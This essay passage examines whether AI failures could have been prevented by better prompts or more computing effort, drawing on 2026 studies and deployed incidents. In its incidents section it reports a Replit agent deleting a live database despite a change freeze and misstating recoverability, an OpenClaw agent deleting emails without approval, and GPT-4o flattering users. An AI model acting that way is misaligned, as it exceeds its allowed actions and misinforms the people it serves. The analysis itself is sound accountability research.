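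Where P falls between the limits depends on whether the same orders are difficult under both settings. If the line never turns a catch into a miss, P is exactly 75%. If misses with the line are independent of misses without it, P is 1 − q₁, which is 99% for a hospital with 1,000 dangerous orders. The true figure is probably in between, since a badly garbled order is likely to be hard to catch under any instructions.

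The same calculation applies to computing effort. For a hospital that already uses the line, fivefold effort reduces the misses from 10 to 4, so it would have had at least a 60% chance of preventing a given miss. For a hospital that uses neither the line nor fivefold effort, making both changes would have had at least a 90% chance.

These limits hold whether or not the assistant's answers are partly random, but they assume that both rates are accurate and describe the same mix of orders. The new line could change that mix if, for example, doctors took less care once they trusted the assistant more. If the hospital found the figure of 10 by counting for a single month, chance could easily have made it 6 or 14, and the lower limit would have been 85% or 65%.

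The failed order also has to be typical, as far as anyone knows. Suppose that 32 of the 40 misses are misplaced decimal points and 8 confusions between drugs with similar names, and that the line leaves 2 decimal errors and all 8 confusions. The lower limit then rises to 94% for a patient injured by a decimal error and drops to zero for one injured by a confusion. Investigators should therefore use the narrowest group for which they have reliable figures, or rerun the patient's own order if the same version of the model is still available.

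### What better instructions change

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 moral dilemmas, such as a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat and a choice between saving a person and saving a robot. Each model chose an action without guidance, and again with a prompt that ranked the values it should follow. One of the four rankings puts harm to humans ahead of harm to animals, and harm to animals ahead of harm to robots. Another forbids direct physical harm to a person and only then asks the model to reduce the total harm.

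Depending on the model, 24.2% to 27.7% of choices were correct by default, meaning that they were the best under the ranking of values whether or not the prompt included it. Another 47.0% to 60.0% were correctable, meaning that the model switched to the best choice once the prompt included the ranking. The remaining 14.0% to 27.4% were uncorrectable. "Correctable" therefore means that the model followed a stated ranking, not that it recognized what was morally right.

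Singh and colleagues ran each dilemma with and without the ranking, so their figures show how many wrong choices the instruction corrected. Mistral Small, the most responsive model, corrected 81% of the choices it got wrong without the ranking. Command-R 7B, the least responsive, corrected 63%.

These repair rates are close to the dosing assistant's 75%, but the models were at an unfair disadvantage because nobody had told them which of the conflicting rankings applied. If only pushing a large man off a footbridge will stop a trolley from killing five people, one ranking requires the push and another forbids it, so no default could satisfy both. Much of the improvement came from supplying this missing information. A hospital would create a similar problem if it had a house rule about which doses to query and left it out of the prompt. The missed overdose is different, because the assistant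 should treat a tenfold overdose as dangerous even without a house rule.

The three categories also omit choices that the ranking made worse. Singh and colleagues separately score how well models follow a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prompt raised this score by only 0.013 to 0.050 on average. That is a small gain if about half of all choices switched to the best option. Perhaps many of the switches made little difference to the score, or other choices got worse.

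Singh and colleagues conclude that only retraining, not prompting, can fix the uncorrectable choices, but they acknowledge that the phrasing of their instructions could explain some of these failures. Training does seem to explain much of the pattern. When saving five people meant pulling a lever that killed one, all ten models pulled it in over 90% of runs. When it meant pushing someone, nine of the ten held back in more than half the runs, even under a ranking that required the push. They complied even less often when it meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or taking a healthy patient's organs. Developers train models to avoid direct violence, and few people would count a refusal to harvest organs as a failure. But if training made a model ignore a sensible instruction, only the developer could have prevented the result, because a better instruction from the deployer would not have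 helped.

An instruction can also prevent one kind of failure by making the model less responsive in general. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then added a sentence claiming that experts, or most people, favored one of the answers. This claim was either correct or misleading, and came in three strengths. With variations in the prompt, the experiment produced 972,000 responses. A harmful flip means that the model abandoned a correct answer after a misleading claim, and a helpful flip means that it corrected a wrong answer after a correct claim.

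Under strong pressure on the moral questions, the models made harmful flips 37.1% of the time. When Kim and Flanigan told them to judge independently of outside consensus, the rate fell to 16.3%. If the two rates cover the same questions, the instruction would have had at least a 56% chance of preventing a given harmful flip. But helpful flips also fell, from 36.8% to 17.2%, so the instruction would also have had at least a 53% chance of blocking a given correction. Whether a deployer should add the instruction depends on how often the people who press the model are right.

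One weakness in the moral half of this experiment is that, before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's answers only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. If a model's answers bear no relation to the answer key, we should expect right and wrong claims to sway it equally, so the balance between harmful and helpful flips may reflect the test as much as the models. On the factual questions, where the models did better than chance, the same instruction made them more selective, raising the average ratio of helpful to harmful flips from 1.59 to 1.95. The instruction is therefore more promising for tasks like dose checking, where arithmetic can settle whether an answer is right.

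### Changes that come from noise

We need to know how often a model's answer changes for no good reason before we credit an instruction with improving it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has the best measurements of this. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged who was at fault in the original posts and in altered versions, which gave 129,156 judgments of altered posts.

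Trivial edits, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the task instructions but not the story had about as large an effect as changing the point of view, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on only 100 original posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input reserved for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

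These quarrels have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict can't be counted as a failure or a repair, but the experiment does measure noise. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the original posts three times unchanged, the three verdicts were not all the same in 8.3% of cases on average, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. They conclude that the effect of trivial edits is within the noise. That comparison overstates the noise, because a single new run departs from the majority verdict less often than three runs disagree among themselves. The comparable noise is probably between 3% and 6%, so even trivial edits seem to have had a small effect.

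Verdicts changed mostly in borderline cases. Across the altered posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, while verdicts that the other person was at fault changed only 8.9% of the time. If medication orders behave the same way, a missed warning on a borderline order is the easiest kind to correct afterward, because almost any change of wording might produce the warning. The same change might remove a needed warning from another borderline order. An investigator who adds a line, reruns the order once and gets a warning has therefore learned very little.

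### Failures of asking and failures of marking

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that earlier evaluations understated models' abilities because models sometimes leave out things they could easily have supplied. They re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written a checklist of what a good analysis should contain for each of several hundred dilemmas. An automated judge compared models' free-form analyses with these checklists. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three frontier models scored between 68.2% and 71.9%.

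Zhu and Lazar then gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the checklists. The lists from the same three models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models improved more, from 53.5–58.4% in their free-form answers to 81.2–86.2% in their checklists. When asked for a list, the models could evidently produce most of the points they had left out of their free-form answers.

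On the capacitarian view, this kind of evidence shows an ability. It shows less about whether the analyses were bad, because a list gains by including everything, while an adviser who mentions every consideration may be less useful than one who picks the three that matter. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist and organizing a sound argument are different tasks, and that nobody has measured how well people do on the second, free-form task.

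Zhu and Lazar also found that many omissions were not clearly failures. Under the benchmark's rules, each criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific to meet this rule and proposed broader wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the models' existing answers against the new criteria, the average across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

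These results call for some caution because the two models that revised the criteria were among those being scored, and broader criteria are easier to meet. After the revision, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, which suggests that the revised test hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Still, the experiment shows how much a failure rate can depend on how answers are marked. To judge whether a failure was preventable, investigators need a standard of failure that was set before the incident, or at least without looking at the answer in dispute.

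### More reasoning, better and worse

Kim and Flanigan also told their models to reason briefly before answering, which changes the instructions and the computing effort together. On the moral questions, harmful flips rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and helpful ones from 36.8% to 51.0%. On the factual questions, harmful flips rose from 31.8% to 47.4%. These figures are averages across models, which differed widely.

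| Model | Harmful flips, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With independence instruction | Chance that reasoning would have prevented a flip | Chance that the instruction would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 34.1% | 3.6% | 0 to 100% | At least 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 48.5% | 16.0% | 29 to 76% | At least 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 35.5% | 28.5% | At least 18% | At least 34% |
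| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5% | 90.7% | 0.4% | 0 to 81% | At least 97% |
| Average of nine models | 37.1% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 0 to 100% | At least 56% |

The last two columns apply the limits derived above to the moral questions under strong pressure. A range of 0 to 100% means that we can learn nothing from the failure rate alone. Reasoning made GPT-4o worse overall, but it might have prevented many of the flips that GPT-4o made without it while causing a larger number of others. A developer who chose to leave reasoning off for GPT-4o would have had a good reason, even if a rerun later showed that reasoning would have prevented a failure for one user.

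Kim and Flanigan say in their summary that reasoning increased harmful flips in seven models, but their model-by-model figures show six. The models they tested are now old, and the strongest was GPT-4o. Better models were harder to mislead on factual questions, though not on moral ones, so the rates for factual questions may be lower for current models.

To see why reasoning did not protect the models from misleading claims, Kim and Flanigan classified 500 written traces from cases in which a model had given in to one. On factual questions, about 35% of the traces reached the correct conclusion, but the model gave the misleading answer anyway. On moral questions, this happened in 16% of the traces. In about 82% of the moral traces, the misleading claim had already entered the reasoning, so the extra computation built on the mistake.

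Models built to reason at length were not much steadier in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude with extended thinking, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the task instructions varied, against roughly 22% to 28% for ordinary models. The reasoning models rechecked their conclusions in 45.8% of the traces that could be read. Their verdicts agreed across versions of the instructions 37.9% of the time when they rechecked under every version, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked.

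When one model rechecked its view of a story, the others usually did too. This suggests that difficult stories cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so rechecking itself may not be what makes models erratic. The same problem arises when interpreting a hospital's logs. If the assistant reasoned longest on the orders it got wrong, those orders may have been the hardest, and a lower effort setting might have done worse. Measuring the effect of effort requires running the same orders at different settings.

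Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested seven families of models with extended reasoning on and off. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or a similar habit. They rated how responsible he was and then said who should get the kidney. Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven families, and by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale in two of them.

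Extended reasoning hardly changed the allocation. With or without it, most models chose to decide at random, although 67.6% of the people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier history. In most of the traces where a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, it acknowledged his responsibility but judged it unfair to count. Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the human majority is right, so the experiment doesn't give a failure rate. It does suggest that extra effort will not remove a failure that comes from a settled priority rather than haste. If a hospital wanted a different rule for allocating kidneys, a stated policy would be more likely to work than a higher effort setting.

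Extra computation has helped more in experiments that specify what the model should do with it. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) addresses the problem that models give more biased answers to some wordings of a question than to others. In its method, the model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite slant, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four model calls instead of one.

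One of their tests uses prompts that invite harmful stereotypes. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 4.7% of them with no intervention and to 1.7% with the full method, so the method would have prevented a given harmful response with a probability of at least 64%. Asking the model to revise its first answer, with no other steps, reduced the rate to 2.9%, which makes the probability for that step at least 39%. More than half of the benefit therefore came from the step that needs the least computing. Lim and colleagues also report that the method cut the average bias score of eight models by 93% on a multiple-choice test. That score measures how far the answers lean towards a stereotype, not how many are wrong, so the 93% is not the share of failures prevented.

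Lim and colleagues studied different failures in different models from Kim and Flanigan, so their results are not a controlled comparison. A plausible explanation for both results is that a general instruction to think first lets the model build on whatever is in the prompt, including a misleading claim, while the instruction to rewrite the question gives it something new to check its first answer against. The dosing assistant's recalculation line does the same, because the recalculated figure can contradict the order.

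### Prompts found after the failure

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) proposes a simple fix, which is to ask a model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers. Hills tried this on ChatGPT-4o with three prompts to which it tended to give flawed answers. One was a medical exam question about a disorder of an organ that does not exist. ChatGPT first chose one of the diagnostic scenarios, and it noted that the disorder appeared to be fictional only when asked the follow-up question. Hills ran each example more than ten times, with similar results.

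He reports no failure rates, and all three examples begin with a flawed answer, so we can't tell how often the question would make a model abandon a correct one. Kim and Flanigan's results give us reason to worry about this. But the question passes one important test of availability. It contains nothing about the case, so a hospital could have asked it after every order without knowing which order was wrong. An instruction that gives the injured patient's correct dose fails that test.

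Most prompts that investigators find after a failure lie between these two. They look general, but the investigators found them by trying different wordings on the case that failed. Suppose the assistant misses a particular order 90% of the time whatever the instructions say. An investigator who tries 20 rewordings, once each, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one succeed, even though none of them helps. Running the successful wording another hundred times would show that it still fails about 90% of the time.

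Searching on a larger set of cases reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the current instructions miss 20 of 50 test errors, and an engineer tries 50 alternatives that are no better, each with a 40% chance of missing any given error. By chance, the best-scoring alternative will typically miss only about 12. The formula would then imply that this alternative would have prevented at least 40% of past failures, although it has no real effect. The engineer has to test it again on errors not used to choose it.

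A wording that fixes the case may also do harm elsewhere. Lim and colleagues compared their method with several simpler debiasing prompts from earlier research. The simpler prompts all reduced the gap between wordings on the multiple-choice test, but they sometimes widened it on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. An investigator who reruns only the overdose order sees the benefit of a new instruction and none of its harms, such as correct orders that the assistant now stops. The investigator should run the instruction on a full month of orders before calling the failure preventable by it.

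Whether a failure could have been prevented also depends on when the fix became known. A hospital that installed its assistant in 2024 could not have used a method that Lim and colleagues published in 2026. But engineers have long known that asking a model to write out its arithmetic can help, so a developer would find it harder to claim that it could not have added the recalculation line.

Investigators could test this claim without relying on anyone's memory of what seemed obvious. They could ask ten engineers who have not heard about the overdose to make the assistant safer. Each would get the hospital's original instructions, a sample of ordinary orders and two days. The investigators would then run the patient's order many times under each engineer's version. If eight of the ten versions usually catch the overdose, a competent team could have prevented it with a reasonable amount of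 work. If only one does, the fix probably looks easy because the investigators already know what went wrong.

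## Records of deployed failures: what could have been changed, and who could have changed it

Experiments can measure what a different instruction would have done, but they involve no company that chose the settings, saw warning signs and had to answer to users afterwards. Failures in deployed products provide that evidence. Two of the cases below mainly concern instructions and two mainly concern computing effort. In the last two, users had already given the right instruction.

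### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its answers became flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, which they say quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day.

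Only OpenAI could change the system prompt. Users could write their own instructions, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out, but those who enjoyed the model's praise had no reason to.

Accounts differ on how much of the problem a better prompt would have prevented. In its longer post, OpenAI attributes the problem to training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. But the programmer Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had since "found an antidote". The launch prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The AI newsletter Interconnects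 reported that OpenAI had changed both the prompt and the model's weights.

These accounts are compatible. If training had already made the model agreeable, an instruction to match the user's tone would have made it more so, and a better instruction would have reduced the problem without eliminating it. That would explain why OpenAI replaced the model as well as the prompt. But OpenAI published no failure rates for either prompt, so we can't calculate the chance that the better one would have prevented any particular bad answer.

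OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The other tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI admitted a bad decision rather than claiming it had no control over what the model wrote, so the remaining question is how blameworthy that decision was. The post describes people who weighed vague doubts against good numbers and trusted the numbers. A volitionist would excuse them unless someone thought at the time that launching was wrong. A capacitarian would probably blame the company, because it knew about the risk and could have built a test for it.

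### Hate speech from Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code around Grok added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The change was live for 16 hours, until xAI took Grok offline on X.

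xAI's staff then experimented with the instructions, removing parts of them to see what changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused. It removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

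According to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI described the cause of Grok's failure as independent of the underlying language model. On this account, the failure is an unusually clear example of a preventable one, because the same model behaved very differently with and without a few sentences in its prompt, and only xAI could remove them.

xAI's plea of lack of control also goes further than the usual one. Nobody at the company chose the posts, and if its account is right, nobody chose the instructions either. That makes the failure look like a slip, in which someone left old code where a later change could revive it.

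This excuse is weak because xAI had warning from two earlier incidents that year, which Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and promised measures to stop employees changing it without review.

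A review of employees' edits might not catch code that adds old text by accident. But after two failures of the same type, an obvious precaution was to inspect and test the complete instructions that reached the model whenever anything around it changed. Even the strict view that Rudy-Hiller defended in 2019, which excuses people for lapses they had no warning of, does little to excuse xAI.

The company's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had deliberately added a published instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, the failure resulted partly from a choice. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, does not appear in the history of its published prompts. We would expect this if the line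 came from abandoned code, but it also means that outsiders cannot check where the line came from or who wrote it.

Musk attributed the failure to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", which shifts some of the blame to the people provoking it. Some users did try to provoke it, but Engadget notes that Grok produced some of the Nazi references unprompted. A company that lets anyone on a social network address its chatbot also has to expect provocation.

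### The broken switch in GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on signals such as how often users switch models themselves.

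Users soon posted examples of simple mistakes in math and geography. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some queries had not reached the reasoning model because the "autoswitcher" had broken for part of the day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, and promised to show users which model was answering and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. He wrote that OpenAI had expected "some bumpiness" because it was releasing so much at once.

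The router picked the fast model, so the model that answered had no control over how much effort went into the answer. It is less certain that a user could have prevented a mistake. According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, a news report, the system kept using weaker models unless people added phrases like "think harder". But the router responds to such phrases, so they may not have worked while it was down. Most users also had no reason to try, since ChatGPT did not show clearly which model had answered.

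OpenAI could have restored the intended effort as soon as it found the fault. It could also have designed the router to fail more safely, for example by sending hard-looking questions to the reasoning model whenever the switch stopped working, though that would have used more computing power. Altman's remark about "some bumpiness" shows that OpenAI expected some kind of trouble, but the phrase is about as broad as "may make errors" and too vague to indicate any particular precaution.

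The broken switch does not explain every mistake that users posted. Axios judged the non-reasoning model to be much less of an advance than the reasoning one, so it would have made some of these errors even with the switch working. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which errors the switch caused without running the same questions through both models.

### A lower default in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model reads, edits and runs a user's code. In early 2026 many users complained that it had become careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

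| What changed in 2026 | What tests before release showed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| On 4 March, default effort fell from high to medium | Slightly worse results, with much less waiting | Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April |
| From 26 March, a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour | Nothing, because the bug passed code reviews and automated tests | Anthropic fixed it on 10 April |
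| On 16 April, a new instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | No loss of quality over several weeks | Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after broader tests showed a 3% drop |

The first change closely matches the low default in the dosing example. Anthropic made it because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic tried to justify the change by claiming that the saved time was worth slightly worse answers, but later called this "the wrong tradeoff". Users gained the time and suffered the errors, so their preference for high effort is good evidence that Anthropic had weighed the two badly.

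Many users could have reversed the change. Anthropic announced it inside the program and later added startup notices and a selector, but most users kept the medium default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that many users thought the company had not made the change clear, and that people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, a related product, or used the desktop version of Claude could not change the default at all. A programmer who could change the setting but dismissed the notice and kept medium effort bears some responsibility for the errors that followed.

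It is also unclear how many errors the lower default caused. A Microsoft researcher quoted by Nolan had set effort to maximum and still found the tool sloppy, so the default cannot explain his trouble. An analysis apparently by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD dated the decline from late February, before the default changed, and found that the model was reading fewer files before editing. Anthropic's head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data, because the company had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. He also said that since early February the model had adjusted how much it reasoned on each task, so the setting was only one factor.

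A small average effect, like that of the length limit, can establish little about a single failure. Suppose the 3% drop means that the model failed 23% of test tasks with the limit and 20% without it. By the formula used for the experiments, removing the limit would have had at least a 13% chance of preventing a given failure. The chance could be much higher if the limit caused some failures and prevented others.

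Some users and competitors suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default to save scarce computing power. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to serve demand. On a quality-of-will view the motive matters, because saving the company money at users' expense shows less regard for them than trying to save their time. Either motive could have led to the same setting, so the setting is not evidence for one over the other.

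### When the user had already given the right instruction

In July 2025 an AI agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that a software entrepreneur was building with it, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent at first told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said that it "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to NDTV, the chief executive also promised a refund and an investigation.

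Blocking the agent's access to the live data would easily have prevented the deletion. Only Replit could build that barrier into the product, and by its chief executive's own standard it should have been there already. The deletion was not clearly preventable in the sense used for the dosing assistant, which concerns instructions and effort. The user had already forbidden the act, so a better instruction would have been hard to find. More reasoning might have helped, but these reports don't show that it would have.

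If the agent were a moral agent, it would have a weaker excuse than the dosing assistant, which nobody had told to recalculate. Tom's Hardware reports that when the user asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation doesn't help to decide the matter. A model can produce such a sentence because people often explain mistakes this way, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

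An agent can also lose an instruction it was given. In February 2026 a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she agreed. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

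Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The shortened version apparently left out Yue's instruction. If so, the agent lacked the instruction rather than disregarding it. It was in the same position as the dosing assistant without its extra line, except that Yue had supplied the instruction.

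The user could hardly have foreseen this from the test inbox, which was probably too small to trigger compaction. Her weeks of success, like the good record of the mother who missed the day-care exit, came from conditions in which the risk was absent. The software's makers were better placed to prevent the failure. They could have kept a user's prohibitions out of the text that gets shortened, or required a click before any deletion. Requiring a click works even if the instruction is lost.

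### How far the records can be trusted

Companies wrote most of what we know about the causes of these failures, because only they had the logs, the full instructions and the earlier versions to test. Their descriptions can affect how much blame they seem to deserve. For example, xAI described its failure as an accident with old code, which is a lighter fault than deliberately instructing a model to be provocative. Admissions that hurt a company are more credible. OpenAI didn't have to reveal that its testers had doubts, so this is probably true.

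Records can conflict even on basic facts. Nolan's article of 14 April described a plan to test high effort for Anthropic's business customers, but Anthropic later said it had returned to high effort for everyone on 7 April. The article may have relied on an older remark. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is an entry in a public incident database. Its summary, which the site labels as machine-written, refers to significant data loss, and the note below refers to permanent loss, although the user had recovered his data. Counting harms from such entries would give a wrong total.

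Near-misses are mostly absent from the record, since companies rarely publish explanations of what went well. This makes warnings look more informative than they were. Suppose OpenAI's testers say that a model feels slightly off before 10 launches, and only one of the 10 goes badly. The public reads about the warning that OpenAI ignored but not about the nine false alarms. To judge how serious the warning was, we would need to know how often launches go wrong with and without such a remark. The hospital's records have the same defect if they include the injured patient but not the overdoses that a nurse caught.

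Finding a fix after a failure doesn't prove that the fix was obvious before it. xAI's staff identified the three lines in the old instructions by experimenting after the offensive posts, when they knew what to look for. A tester who read those instructions beforehand might have worried about a different line, or about none.

When an update causes a failure, judging whether the company could have found a better setting depends less on hindsight, because the better setting was usually the one in use the day before. The company can claim only that it did not know the old setting was better. Anthropic could make that claim about the length limit, which passed several weeks of tests. It could not fully do so for the lower effort default, because its own tests had shown slightly worse answers. At most, it could claim that it underestimated how much users would mind.

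Not knowing about a failure also becomes a weaker excuse as complaints arrive. OpenAI changed its prompt about three days after the GPT-4o rollout began. Anthropic began investigating in early March and restored high effort about five weeks after lowering it. The company says the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, which is plausible for the first few days but less so for the last few weeks.

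Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. That promise shows what the company can do now, but does not prove that it was careless to do less before. It does put Anthropic on notice, as xAI was after May 2025, so a similar failure would be harder to excuse.

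## Experiments on how people assign blame when control was possible but not exercised

Many Claude Code users blamed Anthropic for a lower effort setting that some of them could have raised again themselves, though an outsider might just as easily have blamed the users. Psychologists study situations like this by giving people a short story, called a vignette, changing one detail for some readers, and comparing how much blame each group assigns. Most of the stories concern cars, hospitals or banks. None of them varies whether a better instruction or more computing effort would have prevented the harm, so applying the results to the dosing assistant is an extrapolation.

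### Overrides that nobody could use

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied how the option of taking over from an AI system affects blame. In one vignette, described by Dinerstein (2024) in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035, safer than any human driver, that swerves into traffic and badly hurts two people. Half learned that the car could only drive itself. The other half learned that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen to let it drive.

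Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger. They condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer less liable in that case, though still more liable than the owner. The pattern was the same for a surgical robot that attacks a healthy artery, a program that misses a tumor on an X-ray, and a program that invests a widow's whole fortune in a company that goes bankrupt hours later.

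In the last experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injures a child. Some learned that the AI made as many mistakes as human drivers, and others that it made fewer. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the person who could have taken control as more of a cause of the accident, and thought more about what that person might have done differently. Both reactions were associated with more blame, and participants blamed the person even when the AI made fewer mistakes than human drivers.

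Tracing blame back to the owner's choice of the autonomous mode doesn't justify these judgments, because an earlier choice passes on blame only if something was wrong with it, and choosing the safer driver was the careful thing to do. Arnestad and colleagues report that the effect occurs even when people lack the time or ability to take over, so it doesn't depend on the fair opportunity that capacitarians require. Most of the 97 Americans in another experiment preferred a car with a manual mode, the option that gets people blamed, although it cost 10% more and the car drove better on its own.

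People can be blamed for harm caused by a vehicle they had no way to override. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them could control the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Across seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger. Beliefs about who had more control over the driving did not explain the difference.

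Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could hardly have reacted in time. Their 250 participants read about a partly automated car that crashes when its driver fails to take over after a sudden request. The driver was paying attention in one version and had lost focus in the other four, for a short or a longer time, either by choice (for instance, to look for a podcast) or because their mind had wandered.

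On a 100-point scale, participants rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take over. But they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more for the crash, and blamed the daydreamer about as much as the driver looking for a podcast. Blame ratings for the car and its manufacturer were more than 50 points below the driver's and did not rise when the driver was less able to react.

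Beckers and colleagues expected blame to decrease as the driver's ability to react decreased, but found no sign that it did. Their estimate is imprecise, so a 30-point drop in ability could still have reduced blame by about 7 points. Distraction may also have had opposing effects on blame in these stories, reducing it by making the driver less able to react and increasing it because distraction is itself a failure to do the driver's job.

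An effort menu resembles a manual mode. If people react to it in the same way, they will blame the developer less and a hospital more, because the hospital could have picked a higher setting, even if nobody there knew what the setting did. A developer could then improve its reputation by adding a menu that few customers understand, without making its product any safer.

### When the designers share the blame

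*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, is closer to the dosing case because it includes the people who built and bought the system. In its scenario, an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

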